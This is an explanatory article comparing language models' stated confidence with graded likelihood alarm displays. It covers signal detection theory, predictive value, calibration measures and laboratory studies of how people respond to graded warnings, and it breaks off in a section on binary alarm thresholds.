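# Stated Confidence in Language Models Compared with Likelihood Alarm Displays

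## Detection, probability and calibration

A likelihood alarm display grades its warnings, whereas an ordinary alarm either sounds or stays silent. The display might show a yellow, amber or red light, each with its own measured chance of being right. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also attach a degree of certainty to their output, so the two look similar at first.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, used a simulated chemical plant in which a control system checks containers of product. The system showed an amber light for 18 out of 100 containers, and half of those 18 were faulty. A person who knows this record knows that a container with an amber light has an even chance of being faulty. A language model that ends its answer with "I am 95% sure" gives a more precise and more encouraging statement,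 but it generated that statement in the same way as the answer. Perhaps nobody has counted how often answers with this statement are right, and the rate could be 95% or 60%.

Comparing a language model's stated confidence with a likelihood alarm display requires some detection theory, methods for scoring stated probabilities against outcomes, and a rough idea of how a language model produces its words.

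### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory describes any person or device that must distinguish two states of the world using imperfect evidence. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for radio receivers, and psychologists later applied it to human perception (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*).

The theory starts with a single number, the evidence score. For a smoke detector, this might be the density of particles in the air. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a psychologist who screens children for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, using the total on a checklist as the score. Scores are higher on average when the event (smoke, the disorder) is present, but they vary from case to case, so the scores for events and non-events form two overlapping humps. The threshold is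 a point on the score scale. In the checklist example it is 10, so a child who scores 10 or more gets the diagnosis.

With two states of the world and two responses, there are four outcomes. An alarm during an event is a hit, and silence during an event is a miss. An alarm without an event is a false alarm, and silence without an event is a correct rejection. Two rates are enough to describe all four outcomes. The hit rate is the share of events that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that do.

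Stanislaw and Todorov's worked figure puts numbers on this. Scores for non-events have a mean of 0, scores for events have a mean of 2, and both spread out with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the alarm sounds for 93.32% of events and for 30.85% of non-events. If one moves the threshold up to 1.5, the same two curves give a hit rate of about 69% and a false-alarm rate of about 7%. The detector is exactly as good as before at telling events from non-events; it just sounds less readily. What stayed fixed is the distance between the two humps in standard deviations, which the theory writes as d′ ("d-prime") and uses as its measure of sensitivity:

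$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations. In the example, $z(0.9332) = 1.5$ and $z(0.3085) = -0.5$, so d′ is 2. A d′ of 0 means that the detector cannot distinguish the two states.

Confusing sensitivity with threshold has caused real trouble. In 1949 a radiologist, Garland, pointed out to his colleagues that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that this seemed disturbing and mysterious until it emerged that different thresholds were partly to blame.

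d′ assumes that the distributions for events and non-events are both normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes as the threshold moves, even though the overlap stays the same. The theory also assumes that every case either is an event or is not. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock doubt that this holds outside the laboratory. US rules define a conflict between two aircraft as less than 5 nautical miles of horizontal and 1,000 feet of vertical separation, but a controller with many climbing and descending planes may treat 8 miles as urgent, and may not mind 6 when planes are in level cruise. Generated text presents the same difficulty, since a paragraph can contain four true sentences and one false one.

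### From hit rate to the chance that an alarm is true

An operator looking at a lit alarm needs a number that neither rate supplies, namely the share of such alarms that are true. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Bayes' rule gives it from the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event is present. With $E$ for the event and $A$ for the alarm:

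$$\text{PPV} = P(E \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(A \mid E)\,P(E) + P(A \mid \text{no } E)\,\bigl(1 - P(E)\bigr)}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are hits. The denominator adds the share that are false alarms, so the fraction is hits divided by all alarms.

Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, works through an invented screener for air cargo. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The screener sounds for 90 of those 100, and it also sounds for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items, so the hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate only 0.05. Developers would be pleased with that. But the operator hears 590 alarms, of which 90 are true, and the PPV is 0.15. Silence, on the other hand, is almost perfectly trustworthy here: 9,500 of the 9,510 items that pass without an alarm are harmless. (That share is the negative predictive value.)

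This can be easier to see in odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a threat are 100 to 10,000, or 1 to 100. The alarm is 18 times as likely with a threat as without one (0.90 divided by 0.05), which is strong evidence but raises the odds only to 18 to 100. For this screener's alarm to be right half the time, like the amber light, its builders would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% without losing any hits. Car collisions are also so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound for nothing, as Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*.

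A PPV therefore holds only for a particular detector in a particular setting. The amber light's PPV of 0.5 came from a system with a d′ of 1.7 in a plant where 30% of containers were faulty. If the same system, with the same thresholds, were moved to a plant where 3% are faulty, the amber light's PPV would fall to about 0.07 by Bayes' rule.

A great advantage of the PPV is that people can learn it on the job. An operator who finds out afterwards which alarms were true gradually learns how far to trust them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators learn predictive values more or less accurately in this way, but not the hit and false-alarm rates behind them.

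### Scoring a stated probability

A probability attached to an answer can be good or bad in two separate ways. One is calibration, which is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the confidence is calibrated, one expects 80 of them to be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

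$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Confidence can easily be calibrated without discriminating at all. For example, someone who knows that a model gets 70% of its answers right can assign 70% confidence to every answer. Those ratings are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the user decide whether to believe a particular answer.

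The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by their confidence (say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

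Bins check calibration only approximately, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and no finite set of answers can test every value. Within a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident answers can also cancel out. A graded alarm has less of this problem because each colour is already a bin, so an evaluator can check the amber level by counting the amber alerts and finding what fraction were correct.

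The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence $c_j$ and the outcome $z_j$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and a forecaster states $c$, the expected score is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term does not depend on $c$, and the first is smallest when $c = p$, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the chance she believes in. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not strictly proper, since a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by stating the overall share of right answers every time, even when she knows that some answers are more likely to be right than others.

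The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from signal detection theory, with confidence as the evidence score and right answers as the events. To draw it, one moves a threshold along the confidence scale and plots, at each position, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains the area as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a very overconfident model can still have a good AUROC.

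A made-up example shows how the three measures can differ. A model answers 50 easy questions and gets 45 right, then answers 50 hard ones and gets 25 right, for a total of 70 out of 100. The table below shows three ways of stating confidence in those answers. Ties count as half in the last column.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
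| 90% on easy questions, 50% on hard ones | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% on easy questions, 95% on hard ones | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

ECE does not distinguish between the top two rows, and AUROC does not distinguish between the bottom two. The Brier score ranks all three rows sensibly, but it combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so a bad score does not show which is at fault. Researchers therefore tend to report several measures together. *CALIBER* (2026), for example, reports ECE, AUROC and the Brier score.

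Even the middle row has a weakness, because its confidence depends only on how hard the question is. If the model answered the same question twice, once rightly and once wrongly, both answers would get the same number. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates this kind of score, which reaches a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. So a score can get respectable figures on all three measures even if it does not depend on the answer given.

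How much discrimination a confidence signal needs depends on its use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, for a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Withholding low-confidence answers until only 5% of the remainder are wrong also withholds 52% of the correct answers. Under the normal-curve assumptions above, AUROC can be converted to d′, so this signal can be compared with the alarms. Its d′ is only about 0.8, compared with 1.7 for the chemical plant, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89.

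### Where a language model's words come from

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

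Software then picks one token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Whoever runs the model can set the temperature, $T$. When $T$ is close to 0, the most likely token is picked nearly every time, and higher values give the other tokens more of a chance. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

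Token probabilities don't directly give a model's confidence in a claim, because they are probabilities of text. Multiplying the token probabilities along an answer gives the probability of that exact string. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share the probability between them, although they all make the same claim. A common misconception can also be a very likely string.

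Pre-training, the first stage of training, favours a kind of calibration. It adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The expected penalty is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, a standard result that Guo and colleagues restate for classifiers. But the model learns to match how often a given token comes next in the training text, which differs from how often a claim is true.

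Pre-training produces a text predictor, which may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect which response people prefer. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that kind of scoring, a right answer gets the same score whether the model adds "60% sure" or "99% sure". This stage does not use the penalty that shaped the original token probabilities.

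A language model generates the sentence "I am 95% sure" by sampling tokens, as it does the rest of its output. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the stated confidence as a sample that depends on the question, reasoning and answer before it. The model might give the token "95" a probability of 0.6 and "90" a probability of 0.3, so another run could produce the same answer with "I am 90% sure". The 0.6 is the probability that the model writes "95", which is different from the proportion of answers marked "95%" that are right. Measuring that proportion requires collecting such answers and counting the correct ones, as one would collect and count cases for the amber light.

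## How a likelihood alarm display works

### Why alarms cry wolf

A designer has to set the threshold at which an alarm goes off before anyone can count how often it is right. The best threshold depends on how common the event is and how harmful each kind of error is. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, explains the choice for cockpit systems that warn pilots of other aircraft on a collision course. Such conflicts are rare, so almost every case is an opportunity for a false alarm, which favors a high threshold. But a missed conflict can end in a collision, so designers usually set the threshold low.

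Detection theory turns this trade-off into a rule. If $x$ is the evidence score and $C$ stands for the cost of an error, the alarm should sound whenever

$$\frac{P(x \mid E)}{P(x \mid \text{no } E)} > \frac{1 - P(E)}{P(E)} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The left side is how likely the score is when the event is present, divided by how likely it is when the event is absent. The right side is the minimum this ratio must reach. That minimum is higher when events are rarer and lower when misses do more harm.

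In the simulated chemical plant, 30% of containers are faulty and d′ is 1.7. On a scale where good containers have a mean score of 0 and faulty ones a mean of 1.7, the best threshold is about 1.35 if both errors are equally bad. In every 100 containers, an alarm with that threshold would sound for only 6 of the 70 good ones but miss 11 of the 30 faulty ones. Wiczorek and colleagues gave their binary alarm a much lower threshold, as designers often do, which works out to about −0.14. This alarm misses only 1 faulty container in 30, but it sounds for more than half of the good ones. By the rule above, that is the best setting only if a miss is 12 or 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

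A more sensitive detector would make the choice easier, but the task can limit sensitivity. A conflict alarm has to predict where two aircraft will be, and wind, turbulence or a change of course can make that prediction wrong. Colcombe points out that an alarm could be 100% accurate if it sounded just before the collision, but the pilot would then have hardly any time to turn.

With a low threshold and a low base rate, most alarms are false. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half of the conflict alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false. Operators then respond late or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and Wiczorek and colleagues associate it with PPVs below 0.5. Cazares adds that operators may even turn a threat detector off and accept the risk. So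 events can go undetected even when the alarm misses almost none of them, because operators ignore it.

One benefit of a low threshold is that operators can trust the alarm more when it is silent. Colcombe distinguishes compliance, which is how fast and accurately someone responds when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is getting on with other work while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, so a low threshold increases reliance but reduces compliance. An operator who relies on the alarm so much that they stop looking at the instruments will probably overlook the rare event that it misses.

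### The alarm and the operator as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the alarm and its operator as a single detection system with two detectors in series. The automated detector monitors the process and makes the first decision. If the alarm sounds, the operator may examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act. Both detectors rely on noisy evidence, and the noise is partly shared, so an operator who only rereads the gauge that set off the alarm adds less information than one who checks another source.

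Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's way of monitoring. They concluded that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could bring large gains. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary of the analysis, the alarm and operator together may do better than the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

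In Cazares's invented cargo-screening example, a tiered arrangement sends the 590 items that the first detector flags (90 of the 100 threats and 500 harmless items) to a second, more expensive detector. Its task is easier because 15% of the items it receives contain explosives, compared with 1% of all cargo. It flags 88 of the 90 threats and only 25 of the 500 harmless items, so the PPV of the two detectors together is 0.78.

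This arithmetic holds only if the second detector examines everything the first one flags, and people may not do that. Suppose the second detector is a team of inspectors who are tired of false alarms and open a random half of the flagged items. They will open about 45 of the 100 threats. Now suppose someone raises the screener's threshold until it flags only 90 harmless items instead of 500. Under the normal-curve assumptions, it will then flag 71 threats instead of 90. But if the inspectors respond to the better PPV by opening every flagged item, they will find all 71, many more than before, even though the screener flags fewer threats. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds*, make the same point with a smoke alarm that reacts to the slightest smoke. Its false alarms might lead people to ignore it, which would leave them at greater risk overall.

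### Adding thresholds

A higher threshold improves the PPV by keeping weak evidence from reaching the operator. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tried another remedy, the likelihood alarm display. An ordinary alarm discards most of what the detector measures, since a container just above the threshold sets off the same red light as one far above it. In a likelihood alarm display, the monitoring system computes how likely the event is and shows this in the signal. Detection theory allows such graded responses, although Parasuraman and colleagues note that it typically assumes a yes-or-no response.

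Sorkin and colleagues tested two versions of the alarm in the laboratory, one that used colours to indicate how likely a signal was and one that used synthetic speech. Operators performed a tracking task and also had to judge whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition.

A spoken likelihood alarm puts a likelihood into words, as a language model does when it says how sure it is. But the alarm's designer has chosen the phrases beforehand and assigned each one to a band of likelihood, so the machine only looks up the phrase for the current band. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit display, a synthetic voice said "conflict conflict" for the top stage and "traffic traffic" for the middle one. In one set-up, 10 of the 21 middle-stage alerts were for conflicts.

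Likelihood is also easy to confuse with severity in this display. Its middle stage was for aircraft that would pass at 3 miles, which counted as a conflict, or at 4 miles, which did not. A pilot could reasonably take "traffic traffic" to mean a fairly harmless encounter that is sure to happen, instead of a possible conflict. Many graded warnings do indicate severity. A car's collision warning, for example, may become more urgent as the gap closes. In a likelihood alarm display, yellow and red indicate different probabilities of the same event, with the same consequences.

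### A display for 100 containers

Wiczorek and colleagues report the number of alerts and the PPV for each stage of their alarms. Multiplying the two and rounding to whole containers gives the number of true alerts, and the remaining alerts are false. With these counts, one can rebuild the display step by step.

The binary alarm has a single threshold, at about −0.14. Out of 100 containers, of which 30 are faulty, it sounds for 68. Its PPV is 0.43, so 29 of those 68 are faulty and 39 are good. Only 1 of the 32 containers with a green light is faulty. The monitor displays the same message for all 68 alarms, that the molecular weight is too high.

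To get three stages, the designer keeps this threshold and adds a second one at about 1.8. Only 16 containers score above it, and 14 of them are faulty, so the red alarm has a PPV of 0.88. The other 52 alerts become yellow warnings with the message "potentially too high". They cover 15 faulty containers and 37 good ones, which gives a PPV of 0.29. The second threshold splits the same 68 alerts into a small group that is mostly true and a large group that is mostly false, without catching more faults or removing any false alerts.

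To create four stages, the designer adds a threshold at about 1.0, which divides the 52 warnings into 18 amber and 34 yellow. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for each colour, which is the share of faulty containers that get that colour divided by the share of good containers that get it. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, as the factor of 18 did for the cargo screener.

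| Colour | Message about the weight | Containers | Faulty | Good | Share faulty | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | too high | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.88 | 16 |
| Amber | probably too high | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Yellow | potentially too high | 34 | 6 | 28 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Green | ok | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

A yellow light lowers the chance that a container is faulty from the base rate of 30% to 18%. It is therefore evidence that the container is good, and it is a warning only in comparison with green. In the three-stage version, a yellow light is nearly worthless as evidence because its PPV of 0.29 is almost the same as the base rate.

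Adding stages does not make the detector more sensitive, since d′ is 1.7 in all three versions. An operator who repairs every red and amber container and ignores the yellow ones gets the same result as with a binary alarm whose threshold is 1.0, which is 34 alarms, 23 of them true. The advantage of more stages is that the operator chooses the threshold and can move it, for example by acting on amber when there is time to spare and only on red when very busy. With a binary alarm, the designer has to choose one threshold in advance for every operator and every level of workload.

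### The same display with rare faults

Suppose the four-stage display moves to a plant where only 1% of containers are faulty. The detector and thresholds stay the same, as do the shares of faulty and good containers that get each colour. Out of 10,000 containers, 100 are now faulty. Red lights up for 14 of every 30 faulty containers, or about 47, and for 2 of every 70 good ones, or about 283. The PPV of red is therefore 47 divided by 330, or about 0.14.

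| Colour | Faulty | Good | Share faulty (1% base rate) | Share faulty (30% base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 47 | 283 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Amber | 30 | 1,273 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 20 | 3,960 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Green | 3 | 4,384 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The colours still rank the containers correctly, and a red container is about six times as likely to be faulty as an amber one. But the grades are no longer calibrated, because a grade, like any PPV, is calibrated only for the conditions in which it was measured. An operator who learned in the first plant that red is right 88% of the time would now be wrong on about six of every seven red alerts. Red, the strongest signal on the display, is now about as trustworthy as the cargo screener's ordinary alarm, so people would probably start ignoring it too.

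With a d′ of 1.7, the designer could in principle bring the PPV of red back to 0.88 by moving the red threshold to about 4.5. But red would then light up for only about 1 faulty container in 370, so it would be almost useless.

The other option is a much better detector. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, designed an alarm for simulated engine malfunctions with a base rate of 1%. Each half-hour session had 18 malfunctions. The first threshold produced 100 alarms, 18 true and 82 false. The second threshold divided them into 84 yellow alerts with the word "WARNING", of which 4 were true, and 16 red alerts with the word "DANGER", of which 14 were true. The red stage had the same PPV as in the chemical plant, 0.88, even though malfunctions were much rarer. Achieving this required a d′ of 3.98, which corresponds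 to an AUROC of about 0.998. Experimenters can set a simulated detector to that sensitivity, but engineers would have to build a detector that achieves it on real engines.

### Five conditions

A likelihood alarm display depends on five conditions, and the chemical plant meets all of them because its designers arranged it that way.

Someone has to define the event in advance. The plant has a criterion for molecular weight, so every container either passes or fails, and an inspector could check afterwards whether an alert was true. For the same reason, Wickens and Colcombe defined a conflict as an aircraft that would come within 3 nautical miles. Without such a criterion, two people could calculate different PPVs from the same alerts.

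The display also needs a score that separates events from non-events. If d′ were 0, red, amber and yellow would all have a PPV of 0.30 in this plant, however many thresholds the designer added. If the separation is weak, the designer can make the red stage nearly always right or make it catch many events, but not both.

Someone must also measure how often each colour appears when the event is present and how often when it is absent. Measuring this takes many cases. If an engineer had only the 16 red alerts, 14 of them true, a standard 95% confidence interval for the PPV would run from about 0.64 to 0.97. With a base rate of 1%, it would take about 3,000 containers to collect 14 true red alerts.

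The measured PPVs hold only if the base rate stays roughly where it was during the measurement. Small changes have a limited effect. If the share of faulty containers fell from 30% to 20%, the PPV of red would fall from 0.88 to 0.80, and that of amber from 0.50 to 0.37. An engineer who knows the new base rate can recalculate the PPVs with Bayes' rule, but only if faults still produce the same scores as before. A new kind of fault might produce different scores, and then someone has to measure the stages again.

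Finally, the operator has to know what the labels mean. Bustamante and Bliss told their participants how likely each type of alarm was to be true. Wiczorek and colleagues let theirs practise on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, and then told them the PPVs. The wording on the monitor alone would not have conveyed these. "Potentially too high" was right 29% of the time on the three-stage display and 18% on the four-stage one. "Probably too high" was right only half the time. "Too high" was right 88% of the time on the graded displays but 43% on the binary alarm.

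## What experiments with graded warnings found

Most experiments on graded alarms compare them with a binary alarm that uses the same detector and sounds at the same first threshold, so any difference in performance comes from how people use the extra grades. People did better with the graded alarm in several laboratory tasks, where the experimenters had fixed the error rates beforehand and taught them to the participants. In a cockpit task the grades brought no general benefit, and in one experiment a binary alarm with a stricter threshold outperformed both graded alarms tested. Most participants were students who worked with a simulated detector for an hour or less, so the results may not apply to a working plant or cockpit.

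### Alarms for rare engine faults

The 1988 test by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had only four participants. Their display had four stages, but two of those stages split up the cases in which an ordinary alarm stays silent. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the likelihood alarm did not affect how well people tracked, but it helped them judge the numbers when the tracking was difficult.

Bustamante and Bliss ran a larger test with 30 students, each of whom used both a binary and a graded alarm. The students' main work was to track a target and manage a system of pumps on one screen. A second screen, at a right angle to the first, monitored two engines. When an alarm went off, a student could ignore it or respond by pressing a key to see the oil temperature and pressure, and then either reset the engine or cancel. In the first and last quarters of each half-hour session, the students had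 to track by hand and deal with pump failures. An autopilot did the tracking during the middle half.

With the binary alarm, the students responded to 56% of true alarms and 54% of false ones. These rates were nearly equal because true and false alarms looked and sounded alike. With the graded alarm, they responded to 80% of true alarms and 27% of false ones. In a session with 18 true and 82 false alarms, they therefore looked at the engine data about 37 times instead of 54 and caught about four more malfunctions. The gain in responses to true alarms was larger when workload was high.

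The scoring rules show how useful the grades were. A student who looked when an alarm was true and reset the engine gained 3 points in total, and one who ignored a true alarm lost 3. Looking when an alarm was false and then cancelling it scored 0, while ignoring a false alarm gained 1. If $p$ is the chance that an alarm is true, looking earns $3p$ points on average and ignoring earns $1 - 4p$, so looking is the better choice when $p$ is above 1/7 (about 0.14).

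The binary alarm had a PPV of 0.18, just above this limit, so the best policy was to look every time, which would earn 54 points per session. With the graded alarm, the best policy was to look after every red alert (PPV 0.88) and ignore every yellow one (PPV 0.05), which would earn 110 points. At their actual response rates, the students would have earned about 44 points with the binary alarm and 92 with the graded one, assuming they always did the right thing after looking. These totals leave out the time taken from the main tasks, which would make looking at all 100 alarms even less worthwhile.

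Someone who ignores the yellow alerts gets the better score but misses 4 of the 18 malfunctions, while someone who checks after every alarm catches them all.

Red and yellow alerts also differed in how urgent they seemed, not only in their PPV. Red alerts had stronger wording and a tone of 2,500 Hz, compared with 500 Hz for yellow ones, so the students may have responded partly because red alerts seemed more urgent. Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier research in which PPV had a larger effect than urgency, but their own experiment can't separate the two because every red alert was both more urgent in style and more likely to be true.

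In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, Clark and Bustamante varied how often engines malfunctioned. Likelihood alarms did not change how inclined people were to respond overall, but they made people's decisions more accurate, especially when malfunctions were unlikely. This is encouraging because dangerous events are rare in most places that have alarms.

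### Probability matching and all-or-nothing responding

In the engine task, people could check an alarm before acting on it. To test how much this matters, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, assigned 60 people to four groups in the simulated chemical plant. The groups used either a binary or a three-stage alarm, with or without a way to check the alerts. A new container arrived every 8 seconds, and participants decided whether to repair it while also calculating chemical orders by subtraction.

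Without the option to check, participants responded to about 70% of the binary alarms. With the three-stage display, they responded to 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the warnings. Most of the alerts were warnings, so the overall response rate was lower, at 47%. The cry-wolf effect persisted, but mainly for the warnings, most of which were false.

The 31% is very close to the warnings' PPV of 0.29. Researchers call this probability matching, which means that people respond to roughly the same share of alerts as they believe to be true. The alternative is all-or-nothing responding, in which people respond to nearly every alert of a given stage or to almost none. The group's response to red alarms is a clear example of this.

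Whether people match or respond all-or-nothing depends on the PPV. In another experiment with the same simulated plant, the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the PPV went from 0.5 to 0.9. Below a PPV of about 0.4, many more people ignored nearly every alarm. The laboratory counts a response rate of 90% or more, or of 10% or less, as all-or-nothing, and anything in between as matching. This definition of matching is loose, because it includes people whose response rate is far from the PPV, such as someone who responds to half of the alarms when 88% are true.

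Probability matching sounds reasonable, but it leads to unnecessary errors when nothing except the colour distinguishes a true alert from a false one. Suppose that a share $p$ of the alerts are true and a person responds to a share $r$ of them. The expected number of errors per alert is

$$r(1-p) + (1-r)p = p + r(1-2p)$$

The first term on the left counts responses to false alerts, and the second counts true alerts that the person ignores. The total is linear in $r$, so the person makes the fewest errors by responding to every alert if $p$ is above 0.5 and to none if it is below 0.5. Someone who matches perfectly ($r = p$) makes $2p(1-p)$ errors per alert. That is 21 errors for 100 red alarms with a PPV of 0.88, compared with a minimum of 12, and 41 errors for 100 warnings with a PPV of 0.29, compared with a minimum of 29.

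The dividing line is 0.5 only because both errors cost the same here. In general, it is worth responding when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for responding falls to a probability of 0.2, and a person should respond to all of these warnings.

The groups who could check an alert did so by opening a picture of the container, which showed 15 marks if the container was good and 16 if it was faulty. Those with the binary alarm checked 92% of alarms and repaired the container without checking after only 1%. Those with the graded alarm treated warnings exactly as the binary group treated alarms, but after a red alarm they repaired the container without checking 63% of the time. Both groups made far fewer wrong decisions than people who could not check, and the two alarms no longer differed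 in the number of errors.

The grades still saved time, and participants with the graded alarm completed more orders correctly, whether or not they could check the alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey think these participants had more attention left over because they had fewer alerts to deal with or check. But the check in this experiment was quick and removed all doubt. People may check much less if checking takes several minutes and leaves some doubt.

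People also reported more trust in the graded alarm. When they could check, though, their trust in it fell slightly during the session, while trust in the binary alarm rose. This may be because people with the graded alarm checked mostly warnings, so they mainly looked into cases where the system was wrong and had less chance to see how often the red alarms were right.

### Fewer wrong decisions, but no fewer misses

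Wiczorek and colleagues then added the four-stage alarm to the comparison. They divided 44 students into three groups, one for each alarm. The students had five seconds to decide on each alert and could not check it. They lost 2 points for every wrong decision, whether they had repaired a good container or ignored a faulty one, and gained 1.5 points for every correct order.

The students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm and the most with the binary alarm, and all the differences were statistically significant. They repaired fewer good containers with both graded alarms than with the binary one, but the number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly among the three groups.

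Estimating the errors from the average response rates shows why. Because only the colour distinguished the alerts, participants presumably responded to true and false alerts of the same colour equally often. The table below applies this assumption to 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and includes the one faulty container with a green light. Each figure is rounded separately, so the errors in the middle row do not quite add up.

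| Alarm | Alerts people responded to | Faulty containers missed | Good containers repaired | Total errors | Fewest errors possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 38 of 68 | 14 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
| Three-stage | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 13 | 11 | 23 | 18 |
| Four-stage | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 10 | 9 | 19 | 18 |

With the binary alarm, people ignored 30 of the 68 alarms, including many for containers that the graded displays would mark red. With the three-stage alarm, they repaired all 14 of the faulty containers marked red, but only 3 or 4 of the 15 marked yellow. Compared with the binary alarm, they repaired more of the faulty containers in the red group but fewer in the yellow group, and the total number of missed faults hardly changed. They made about half as many unnecessary repairs, because most of the alerts they now ignored were false.

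The estimate for the four-stage alarm is a few misses lower, but the difference is too small to be statistically reliable with groups of about 15. Misses are usually the more dangerous error, and Wiczorek and colleagues stress that the graded alarms did not reduce them.

The students completed about the same number of orders with each alarm, unlike the participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that this is because the students responded to only about 55% of the binary alarms, compared with 70% in the earlier experiment, so the binary alarm took up less of their attention.

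There is little evidence on whether still more stages would help. Shurtleff (1991) asked people to identify polygons as friends or foes with the help of a binary alarm or a graded one with four, six or eight stages. They did significantly better with four or eight stages than with the binary alarm, but results with the graded alarms did not differ significantly from one another. St. John and Manes (2002) found that people with no second task to distract them searched more accurately with a six-stage display than with a binary one. Neither experiment included a three-stage alarm, so the advantage might have come from having any grades at all.

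### A binary alarm with a stricter threshold

The last column of the table shows the fewest errors that a perfectly consistent person could expect to make. With the binary alarm, someone who responds to every alert repairs 39 good containers and misses 1 faulty one, for 40 errors. Someone who ignores every alert misses all 30 faulty containers. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the best response is to ignore the alarm, so the person does no better than with no alarm at all. This is expected because the alarm's PPV of 0.43 is below the dividing line of 0.5.

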